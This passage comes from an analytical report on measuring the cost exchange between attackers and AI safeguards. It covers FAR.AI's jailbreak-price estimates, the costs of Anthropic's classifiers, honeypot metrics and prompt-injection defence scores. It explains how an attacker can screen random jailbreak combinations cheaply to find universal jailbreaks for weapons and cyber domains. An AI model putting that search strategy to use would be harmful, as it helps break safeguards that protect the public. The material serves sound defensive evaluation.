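Irregular recommends this metric for attackers who have many possible targets, can retry cheaply and need to succeed only occasionally. It suits a state intelligence service less well. If one failed attempt would alert the target, the service cares more about its chance of succeeding within a few tries than about the cost of a thousand tries.

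### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

A criminal who wants a model's help with a long project needs it to answer many requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes a model comply with most harmful requests in a domain. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, which published the first edition of their *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026.

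The team built 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random and tested them on four leading models. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. A candidate counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

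From these results the team calculated what a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. This imagined attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order. The attacker screens each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, including the first eight, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 78. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

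cost = c × [8 + s × 95] × (V ÷ W) × R

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the model's published prices and the amount of text. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts in the screen, and the share *s* that survive it get 95 more. V is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V ÷ W is roughly how many candidates the attacker works through for each one that passes. R corrects for near-duplicates.

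Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and 10 of the 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through about 100 candidates. If none of the successes are near-duplicates, R is 1 and the expected cost is about $128. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every candidate, and the cost would be $1,030.

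Screening saves so much because it takes only a few requests to identify a bad candidate. A candidate that works on 10% of requests has a 0.5% chance of passing the eight-request screen, compared with 99% for one that works on 80%.

The longer test is expensive because proving reliability takes many attempts. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The team wanted at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate was only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate was 85%:

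[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 103

The pass mark of 78 is looser than this calculation implies. Before calculating each candidate's chance of passing, the team also adjusts the candidate's measured success rate, lowering rates below about 77% and raising those above. After that adjustment, the chance of passing is about 1% for a candidate measured at 70%, more than a third for one at 75%, and about 97% for one at 80%. The attacker therefore pays for a sample large enough to keep false acceptances to 5%, but uses a pass mark that allows many more.

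The correction for near-duplicates compares the techniques used in each pair of successful candidates, ignoring techniques common to every candidate. If two candidates share half of all the techniques that appear in either, their overlap is 0.5. With ten equally strong successes and the same overlap between every pair, R would be 1 for an overlap of 0, 5.5 for an overlap of 0.5, and 10 for an overlap of 1. When the overlap is 1, the attacker's expected cost is the same as if only one of the ten existed.

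Timm and colleagues argue that ten variants of one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses, but this isn't true of the attacker they imagine, who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool. If 10 candidates in 1,000 work, the chance of picking one on the first draw is 1% whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a caution about other attackers. An attacker whose pool lacked that one idea would find nothing, whereas ten separate weaknesses would probably show up in many different pools.

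### How the attacker's method changes the price

The report gives prices for the attacker who screens candidates and for a "blind" attacker who runs the full 103-request test on every one:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
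| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry is "over $14,200".

Both attackers face the same safeguards, but screening cuts the price by a factor of 5 to 11. It can also change which domain looks weakest. For Gemini, chemical misuse is the cheapest of the four priced domains for an attacker who screens and the second most expensive for one who doesn't.

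The team also varied its other assumptions and compared each model's median price across the five domains. With a screen of three requests instead of eight, the median fell from $164 to $122 for Grok and from $393 to $285 for Gemini. With a screen of 30, it rose to $323 for Grok and $979 for Gemini because screening itself became expensive. The price also rose roughly in proportion to the length of the confirmation test, which the team varied from 21 to 441 requests.

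Counterintuitively, the estimated price falls as the attacker demands a more reliable jailbreak. By the team's sample-size formula, confirming a 60% success rate takes 142 requests, while confirming a 90% rate takes 25, because a fixed margin of ten percentage points is easier to detect near 100%. Fewer candidates meet the higher standard, but the savings on tests outweigh that. A large part of the price is therefore the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works, which a less careful attacker could avoid.

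Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting, and no setting produced a price for the other two models. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the dollar amounts, but it holds only if both models are assumed to face the same attacker. The median cost of breaking Gemini is $285 with a three-request screen, while the median cost of breaking Grok is $925 without screening. A reader who took those two numbers from separate reports would conclude that Grok had the better safeguards.

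Skill may matter even more than screening. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 candidates were universal in at least one domain for Grok, compared with 63 of 1,000 when the combinations were random. An attacker drawing from the expert's pool would need one or two candidates on average, instead of about 16. For Gemini, the averages are about two and 56. But the attacker would have to be such an expert or hire one, and the dollar figures exclude the cost of that time. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

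Grading errors push the estimates in the other direction. The team used an AI system to decide which replies were harmful. On 600 replies that humans also labeled, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a candidate that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. The real number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher than reported, and the real price lower. Timm and colleagues found broadly similar error rates for the two models with many successes, so the misses probably don't explain the ranking.

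The most widely publicised figures come from a simpler calculation. FAR.AI divided its total spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. This is Irregular's expected cost per success, counting each universal jailbreak as a success. It measures something different from the figures in the table, because it spreads the cost over dozens of jailbreaks, some of them near-duplicates, when an attacker may need only one.

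The two methods also give different answers about where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four priced domains, at $206. The summary also gives $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". But a jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count towards that average, and the team found none for Grok in biology.

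### When the search finds nothing

An entry of "over $14,200" means that no candidate was universal for that model and domain. Such a value is right-censored, meaning that the test stopped before the event occurred, so the true value is known only to exceed some limit. The researchers discussed here handle this in three ways. He et al. record a failed request as if it had succeeded on the last permitted query. Ehghaghi et al. record the compute needed as infinite if fewer than half the requests succeed within ten queries, although an eleventh query might have been enough. Timm et al. give a lower limit, which is the most informative of the three if readers understand where the limit comes from.

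A formula called the rule of three gives a lower limit on an attacker's cost. If a share *p* of all possible candidate attacks work, the chance that none of *n* random candidates works is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of candidates work, and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one candidate gives the lower limit in dollars.

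The limit grows with the size of the test, even if the safeguards stay the same. If FAR.AI had tried 100 candidates and found nothing, the same method would have given a limit of about $1,420. With 10,000 unsuccessful candidates, the limit would have been about $142,000. A developer could therefore advertise a higher minimum price just by paying for a longer unsuccessful test. Irregular similarly says that when no model has solved a hacking task, the evaluator should state how much was spent trying, because failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2.

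Another reason to doubt that $14,200 measures each model separately is that the same limit appears for all four models and both kinds of attacker, although a blind attacker makes about 13 times as many attempts on a hopeless candidate. A rough check for Grok's biology entry gives much lower limits. At $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, the random search against Grok cost about $3,650. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so the average attempt cost at most about 9 cents. With no successes, there are no near-duplicates to correct for, and the formula gives a limit of about $240 for an attacker who screens and $3,100 for a blind one. The published figure looks like a common ceiling for the whole test rather than a limit specific to Grok.

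The limit also applies to the average cost, so some attackers could pay less. If the average cost of finding a jailbreak by random search were exactly $14,200, an attacker would still have about a 7% chance of finding one within the first $1,000. The limit covers only random search. The team left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. The test therefore doesn't show whether finding a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 with such a method would cost less than $14,200.

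FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost for the two strongest models "above $14,200 and rising". A longer unsuccessful search would raise this lower limit, but that wouldn't mean the models were becoming harder to break. The "hundredfold gap" in the title compares the $14,200 limit with the simple average of $58. With the table's figures for both sides, the gap between Grok and the strongest models is at least 139-fold for chemical misuse and at least 69-fold for cyber. For the blind attacker, it is at least 15-fold to 20-fold, leaving out biology. The strongest models probably do have much better safeguards, since the same 1,500 candidates produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the other two models and none in them, but this test can't show how many times better those safeguards are.

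### The missing baseline

All the figures above are total costs of attack. The imposed cost excludes what the attacker would have spent anyway, such as the $15 for the burglar's pick, so measuring it requires a baseline, the cost of getting the same result without the safeguard.

For Irregular's hacking challenges, the total cost to an attacker could be much higher than the cost imposed by safeguards. The network challenge is hard, and an attacker would pay for many failed runs even if the model had no safeguards. If a success would cost $900 without safeguards, they add only $65 of the $965 total. If the model would succeed on its first $7 run without them, they add $958. Irregular's figure is useful for judging what an attacker can afford, but not for judging how much of the cost is due to safeguards.

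The problem is smaller for a universal jailbreak. Nobody needs to jailbreak a model that has no safeguards, so nearly all of the search cost is imposed cost, as long as the model would otherwise have given useful answers. Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse, which would be a further cost to the attacker. Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the harmful answers were accurate, but they cite recent research suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

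The team reports what it calls baseline results, measured with the safeguards switched on. It sent each model all 360 requests without any jailbreak, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Grok answered 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. These results show how well the safeguards stop a plain request, but a baseline for imposed cost would require the same model with its safeguards switched off, which a developer can arrange more easily than an outside tester.

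Comparing the time needed for different topics within existing models gives a rough substitute. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. The difference suggests how much time the stronger biological safeguards add, although the ten-minute figure already includes the effect of ordinary safeguards.

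Ehghaghi and colleagues come closer to a proper baseline. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a version that had received extra safety training. The table shows the compute needed to succeed on half the requests, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Original model | With extra safety training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | +3.3 |
| Prompts rewritten by a second model | 31.3 | 44.8 | +13.5 |
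| Gradient search | not reached in 10 queries | 189.0 | negative, size unknown |

The training made two attacks harder and the third, gradient search, easier. Gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests against the original model and 67% after the training. The researchers attribute the increase to training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings of text that gradient search produces.

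An attacker needs only one method that works, so the imposed cost is found by comparing the attack that took the fewest operations before the training with the one that took the fewest after it, not by averaging the three rows. Templates took the fewest both times, and the training added 3.3 trillion operations, an increase of about 16%. A modern data-centre chip can perform that many extra operations in well under a second.

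## What belongs in the cost of the safety measure?

The cost of a safeguard is spread over several parties. A company that runs an AI model can read its own computing bill, but its customers bear much of the rest, and their losses never appear in its accounts. Counting only the bill is like counting the price of an interceptor without the ship that fires it. For a model that customers reach through a provider, the main costs are:

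| Cost | Who bears it first | How it changes with use |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | Provider | Mostly fixed, but recurs with each new version |
| Computing | Provider | Rises with each request, and faster if more requests look suspicious |
| Delay | Users | Rises with each request |
| Human review | Provider, and users waiting for a decision | Rises with the number of flagged requests |
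| Wrong refusals | Users with legitimate requests | Rises with legitimate use, especially close to a forbidden topic |
| Worse answers | Users | Rises with each answer affected |

If the provider spends $100 more on computing and raises its prices by $100 to cover it, the total cost is still $100. An analyst who adds the two figures counts the same cost twice.

### Development and testing

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) advise developers to budget for countering threats when they first plan an AI system, including the staff, data, computing and test facilities required. Few developers publish such budgets, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published part of the one for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are AI models that check users' inputs and Claude's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that another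 model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it. Anthropic paid the testers $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. Most of the money depended on the testers' success, so hiring the same people by the hour might have cost far more. The $95,000 also excludes the cost of Anthropic's staff and of training the classifiers.

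The fixed cost of $95,000 comes to 9.5 cents per request over a million requests, and less than a hundredth of a cent over a billion. A marginal ratio leaves this cost out, which is reasonable only while the existing safeguard still works. Anthropic's testers later found two new kinds of attack on the classifiers, and the company built a replacement and tested it for another 1,736 hours. When attackers improve, the developer has to pay a fixed cost again, as the missile defender does for a second radar.

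### Computing, and what the percentage is a percentage of

Sharma and colleagues estimated the computing overhead of their improved classifiers at 23.7%. They took 1,000 exchanges, averaging about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then priced the tokens that Claude and the classifiers would process at Anthropic's public rates. The 23.7% is therefore an increase in list price, which may differ from the increase in what Anthropic spends on chips and electricity. It also depends on the mix of input and output in the traffic, and about 97% of the tokens the classifiers read were input.

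A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the earlier design's compute use at 100. A vulnerability here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful requests.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
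| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings in the last two rows come largely from not running the larger classifier on every request. In the third system, a small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost per request is therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of always running the larger classifier. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces while writing its reply, which adds almost no cost. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls from 43% to 5.5%, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers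 report. Newer models and better engineering also reduced costs. Updating the larger classifier alone cut its cost by a factor of three.

The protection seems to have held up, although the last column can't show that the fourth system is stronger than the third. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate they would have found about 1.7, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

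The size of the saving depends on what the new system is compared with. The paper's abstract gives a fortyfold reduction relative to the second system, the most expensive of the four. The reduction relative to the earlier design is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, gives an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. That 1% is a percentage of the model's cost, while the 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old safeguard's cost. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5% of a 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

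The percentage added also depends on the choice of model, because a check that costs a tenth of a cent adds 1% to a ten-cent request and 5% to a two-cent request. This may be why reported figures differ. Longport, an investment platform, summarises an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that classifiers add about 5% to the cost of running the models.

The cost of a two-stage design also depends on who is using the service. If half of all requests looked suspicious, which an attacker could bring about, the fourth system would run its larger classifier nine times as often. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes the tone of text an AI agent retrieves. The attack increases the tokens the agent uses for verification by up to 194% without changing its final answer.

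### Wrong refusals

Sharma and colleagues ran the improved classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant.

That version looked only for content about chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same methods with a broader constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, wrong refusals were about 1.74% of traffic. The prototype that outsiders had attacked refused about 44%. Its record against those attackers therefore belongs with the 44% refusal rate, not with the 0.38%, which comes from a different version.

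An average over all traffic also hides how much more the safeguard affects some users than others. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals for users in general. They wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from a test called GPQA and 1.5% of easier chemistry questions from another test, MMLU. A chemist might reasonably find the safeguard burdensome even if most customers never notice it.

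Cunningham and colleagues tested the newest system in a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores real traffic without blocking anyone. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and would have refused 0.05% of it. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is correct from a starting point of 0.38%. The drop is 32% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the earlier design. The two middle systems refused less than the newest one does. The 0.05% counts every request the system would have refused, so the number of wrong refusals is lower if some of those requests were real attacks.

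These refusal rates become a cost only when someone puts a value on a refusal. That value depends on who is refused, because a student who rephrases the question loses a few seconds, while a company whose product stops working in front of a customer may lose the customer.

### Delay, review and worse answers

Delay is partly a design choice. Anthropic wanted users to see a reply as Claude writes it, so the output classifier in the first system judged the text token by token. A different kind of classifier was more accurate in tests, but the researchers chose the less accurate one because it made token-by-token judgment easier, giving up some accuracy to spare users a wait.

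Delay matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A half-second check is barely noticeable in a chat, but an agent that makes 200 checked calls to other software, one after another, waits 100 seconds for the checks. Agents also have to check the material they fetch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues that the relevant price of a token includes the expected cost of turning untrusted text into something the agent can rely on.

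Human review is the cost that scales worst. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per case. Reviewing the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on would take about 1,800 hours per million requests, while reviewing the 0.05% that the whole system refuses would take about 17 hours. Reviewers also get tired, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that people who face too many alerts begin to approve them automatically. Protection then gets worse while the payroll stays the same, so the defender cost doesn't reflect the decline.

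A safeguard can also make the answers it allows less useful. This is mainly a risk for measures that change the model or restrict what an agent may do, since a classifier that only blocks or allows answers doesn't change the ones it allows. Like the imposed cost, this loss has to be measured against a baseline. With IPIGUARD, a defence in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, an agent could complete 67.7% of its ordinary tasks. That is a small loss if the agent could complete 70% without the defence, but a loss of about a quarter if it could complete 90%.

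A jailbreak can make the model's answers much worse, which is a cost to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaking techniques on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

### Few studies measure all of this

Shahriar and colleagues looked at how researchers report these costs for AI agents. Of the 92 papers in their survey that proposed or evaluated a defence, 18 (19.6%) measured security, usefulness, token consumption and delay together. Another 23 measured security and usefulness but paid less attention to computing, and 15 measured security and computing. The largest group, 36 papers, discussed cost only in words or in theory. Of the 86 papers on threats, only 14 gave the tokens or time an attack takes. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), which covers agents that do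 security work themselves, found cost or token figures in 32% of papers.

Even complete figures don't provide a valid ranking of defences. The survey lists a filter that takes 0.06 milliseconds, a guard that takes 6.3 seconds and 6,116 tokens per task, and a system called PROVSEEK that takes about 30 minutes and 440,000 tokens. PROVSEEK investigates attacks after they have happened, when half an hour may be acceptable, while the filter has to act before the agent reads a message. Shahriar and colleagues warn that each defence ran on its own tasks and hardware, so ranking them from these numbers would be uninformative.

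### One filter, three ratios

The choice of which costs to count can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a filter checks a million requests to a model that costs one cent per request to run, or $10,000 in total. The filter adds 1% to the computing bill, which is $100. It wrongly refuses 500 requests, and each refusal costs the user $5, which adds $2,500. Staff who review flagged requests cost another $5,000. If the filter imposes $7,600 of extra cost on attackers, that is 76 times its computing cost but only equal to its total cost.

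| Costs counted | Defender cost | Ratio (attacker ÷ defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $100 | 76 |
| Computing and wrong refusals | $2,600 | 2.9 |
| Computing, wrong refusals and review | $7,600 | 1 |

All three ratios describe the same filter and the same attackers. Including the cost of development would lower the ratio further. If the filter cost $1 million to build and lasts for a billion requests, development adds $1,000 to the cost of each million requests, and the ratio falls to 0.88. If it lasts for only 100 million requests, the ratio falls to 0.43.

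The cost assigned to each refusal is the least certain number here. At $1 instead of $5, the ratio with all three running costs is 1.4, and at $20 it is 0.5. Which of two safeguards is cheaper can also depend on it, as with the third and fourth systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the $10,000 bill, the fourth system would save about $576 in computing per million requests compared with the third, but it would refuse 140 more. If all of those extra refusals were mistakes, the fourth system would cost more overall whenever a wrong refusal costs more than about $4.11. The researchers measured the two refusal rates on different traffic, so the gap of 140 may not be real.

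Leaving out the users' costs can also lead a provider to make the safeguard worse. Suppose the provider in the example dismisses its reviewers, and without them the filter wrongly refuses 2,000 requests instead of 500. The provider's own costs fall from $5,100 to $100. If attackers still face the same $7,600, the ratio based on the provider's costs alone rises from 1.5 to 76. But users now lose $10,000 instead of $2,500, so the total cost rises from $7,600 to $10,100, and the ratio that includes users' costs falls from 1 to 0.75.

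## Can both costs be combined in one meaningful number?

Dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's is simple when both are in dollars. But many of an attacker's losses have no price, like the burglar's nine minutes in view of the street, and defenders often record their own costs in tokens, seconds or staff hours. To get one number, someone has to choose exchange rates between these units, and that choice can change the result more than the measurements do.

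### The Deception Exchange Rate

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that attracts intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to it, so anyone who does is probably hostile, and the effort they spend exploring it is wasted. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, describe a honeypot that imitates a Linux server. Standard decoy software called Cowrie answers common commands from fixed code, and a language model makes up replies to the rest. The researchers argue that defenders should judge a decoy by the cost exchange it imposes, not by its realism or the attacks it detects. They propose a measure called the Deception Exchange Rate (DER):

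DER = Σ wᵢBᵢ ÷ (shared costs + Σ state costsᵢ + AI costs + human costs + risk)

Bᵢ is the effort that attacker *i* wastes in the decoy, and wᵢ weights that effort by how much the attacker matters to the defender. State costs come from keeping a record of what each attacker did, so that a returning intruder finds the files he left behind. The last three terms cover running the language model, staff time, and the risks the defender accepts by letting intruders in.

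The attacker's effort combines four things that the defender can observe:

B = α₁(t ÷ tₘₐₓ) + α₂(c ÷ cₘₐₓ) + α₃(v ÷ vₘₐₓ) + α₄(x ÷ xₘₐₓ)

Here *t* is the time spent in the decoy, *c* the number of commands, *v* the number of visits and *x* the complexity of any files the attacker uploads. Normalisation divides each measure by its largest value in the experiment. This turns quantities in different units into fractions between 0 and 1, which an analyst can add together. The evaluator chooses the weights α₁ to α₄, which add up to 1. The defender's costs are normalised in the same way.

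The researchers illustrate the calculation with one session. The intruder typed about 18 commands, compared with about 40 in the busiest session, stayed about a third as long as the longest visitor, and came twice. With equal weights, the effort score is about 0.29. The defender's normalised costs add up to about 0.6, so the DER is 0.29/0.6, or about 0.5. The researchers don't give the maximum for visits or uploads, but a score of 0.29 implies that the normalised values for visits and uploads add up to about 0.38.

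Other weights give very different results for the same session:

| Weights | Attacker's effort score | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| All on commands | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| All on time | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| All on uploads, if the intruder uploaded nothing | 0 | 0 |

In missile defence, a ratio of 1 means that the two sides spend the same amount. The DER has no such break-even point because it measures each cost as a fraction of its own maximum, and a third of the longest visit could be ten minutes or ten hours. A DER of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker spent half as much as the defender. This normalisation also removes the difference between large and small costs. An hour of staff time and a kilobyte of storage both count as 0.5 if each is half its own maximum, unless the evaluator adds further weights.

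The weights for different attackers matter just as much. If 100 automated scanners each score 0.05 and one skilled intruder scores 0.9, then with equal weights the scanners supply 5 of the 5.9 points in the numerator. A defender who cares mostly about the skilled intruder would have to give him at least about 5.6 times the weight of each scanner for his effort to count more than theirs combined.

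### Does the ranking hold?

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues say that the DER should be used only to rank designs under a fixed set of weights. That is a sensible restriction, but fixed weights don't guarantee a stable ranking, because the maximum values also affect it. Say that intruders spend 30 minutes and type 12 commands in decoy A, and spend 15 minutes and type 20 commands in decoy B. The decoys cost the same to run, and time and commands each get half the weight. If these are the largest values in the experiment, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.75:

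A = ½(30/30 + 12/20) = 0.80

B = ½(15/30 + 20/20) = 0.75

Now an intruder in a third decoy leaves a connection open for two hours. The maximum time becomes 120 minutes, so A falls to 0.43 and B to 0.56:

A = ½(30/120 + 12/20) ≈ 0.43

B = ½(15/120 + 20/20) ≈ 0.56

B now ranks first, although neither decoy has changed. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing reference values in advance, such as one hour and 50 commands, and keeping them for every comparison.

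The two halves of the ratio also rest on different kinds of evidence. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues point out that defenders can measure their own costs directly but have to infer the attacker's from behaviour. In the example, the defender used about 4,900 tokens over four calls to the model, which took 4.4 seconds of computing, or about 0.3 watt-hours if the machine drew 250 watts. Time in the decoy is a much weaker guide to the attacker's cost. The formula scores a script that holds a connection open all night at almost no cost higher for time than an expert who leaves after losing ten valuable minutes.

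The researchers haven't yet tested the decoy on attackers whose costs they can measure. They propose using AI attackers that run on the same models as the decoy, so that differences in ability don't distort the result. Until then, they say, nobody should claim a favourable exchange unless it holds under conservative assumptions about the attacker's effort.

### A cheaper decoy, or a better one?

The researchers did measure how much they reduced the decoy's token use. Their first version used about 13,134 tokens per session. They cut this to about 4,855 by letting Cowrie answer more of the commands, storing earlier replies and sending less text to the model.

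The same saving could raise the DER a lot or not at all. If tokens were the defender's only cost, the DER would rise 2.7 times with no change in the attacker's burden. If tokens were half of the original cost, it would rise about 1.5 times. If every session's cost fell by the same proportion and the evaluator then recalculated the maximum, the DER wouldn't change, because each session would still use the same fraction of the maximum.

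The saving lets a defender run more decoys, but savings can also make a decoy less convincing. One model, Gemma 4 26B, gave plausible replies to about 97% of commands when the researchers tested it alone, but only about 57% when it first ran inside the honeypot. There, Cowrie answered the easy commands and left the hard ones to the model. The model also sometimes printed its reasoning on the screen, and text such as "The user wants to..." makes it obvious that the shell is fake. The researchers fixed these problems and reached about 100% on a set of 13 commands.

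If they hadn't, intruders might have left sooner. With a decoy that costs 63% less to run, the ratio would rise by about 35% even if intruders spent half as much effort in it. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues call the DER an efficiency metric, and they use a separate condition to decide whether the burden is large enough to change an attacker's mind.

### Usefulness minus attacks, per token

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, combine protection and cost in a different way. They tested defences for AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Their own system, RATION, checks an agent's actions against the user's request and against the number of steps and tokens that similar tasks normally take. To compare the defences, they calculate

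efficiency = (tasks completed under attack − attack success rate) ÷ tokens used

The table shows some of the results for telecom tasks, with the two rates as percentages and the tokens in millions. The last column recalculates the score on the assumption that a successful attack does ten times as much harm as a completed task does good. The score isn't a cost-exchange ratio, because it leaves out the attacker's cost, but a reader could misuse it in the same way.

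| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks successful | Tokens (millions) | Efficiency | Efficiency if attacks count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 42.3% | 1.63 | 23.5 | −210 |
| Spotlighting | 78.0% | 31.7% | 1.63 | 28.4 | −147 |
| Twin Agent | 80.3% | 25.5% | 2.82 | 19.4 | −62 |
| Tool Filter | 16.2% | 9.0% | 0.68 | 10.6 | −109 |
| Progent | 77.2% | 30.5% | 4.29 | 10.9 | −53 |
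| RATION | 79.2% | 6.4% | 2.17 | 33.5 | 7 |

Under the researchers' formula, an undefended agent scores higher for efficiency than seven of the ten defences they compared, although all ten reduced successful attacks. Twin Agent, which keeps untrusted material away from the part of the agent that can act, prevented about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. It scores below the undefended agent because it used 1.19 million more tokens, which would cost about $12 at $10 per million. The formula leaves out the cost of a successful attack, so it can't show whether the $12 is worth spending.

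The subtraction also implies that one more completed task exactly makes up for one more successful attack. That might be reasonable if the attack makes the agent recommend the wrong restaurant, but not if it makes the agent send a customer's savings to a stranger.

Changing this exchange rate exposes a worse problem. When the numerator is negative, using more tokens raises the score, because dividing by a larger number brings the result closer to zero. In the last column, Progent therefore scores better than Twin Agent even though it completed fewer tasks, let more attacks through and used more tokens.

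This can happen without changing the weights. On another of the four test sets, AgentDojo, the undefended agent completed 58.2% of its tasks under attack, while 62.5% of the attacks succeeded. The difference is −4.3 percentage points, so using twice as many tokens to get the same results would have improved the agent's efficiency score.

RATION's lead in Du and colleagues' telecom test doesn't depend on the formula. It had the lowest attack success rate, and it did better than four of the other nine defences on usefulness, security and token use. No weighting of the three could put any of those four ahead, as long as more usefulness counts as good and more successful attacks and tokens count as bad.

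### Scale disappears

A ratio stays the same if both of its parts double, so it can't show how large either one is. That is why the $100 lock looked better than the steel door that would have stopped the burglar. For the same reason, a measure can have an excellent ratio and still be unaffordable. *When Cost-Effective Interventions Are Unaffordable* (2017) discusses this problem in global health, where cost-effectiveness analysis accounts for affordability only indirectly and incompletely.

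A defender also can't use a ratio alone to decide how much to spend in total. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, argues that a government should spend more on an activity if the extra output is worth more than the other things the money could buy. To apply that rule to a safety measure, the defender needs to know what an extra dollar of burden on attackers is worth, but the ratio gives only the cost of imposing it.

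Scale also causes a problem when a measure works only once it is complete. Suppose a company has five entrances to its network, and a stronger login check costs $1,000 per entrance. With checks on four entrances, attackers use the fifth and pay nothing extra. A check on the fifth forces every attacker to deal with the stronger login, which adds $20,000 to their costs. The ratio is 0 for each of the first four checks, 20 for the fifth and 4 for all five together. A manager who tests one check at a time will give up after the first, although the complete set is a good purchase.

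RAND's *Increasing returns in military production functions* (1966) examines when an analyst must settle the overall level of military spending before comparing the return on each additional dollar. Similarly, the marginal ratios for the login checks can be useful only after the company decides whether to cover every entrance.

### Small denominators

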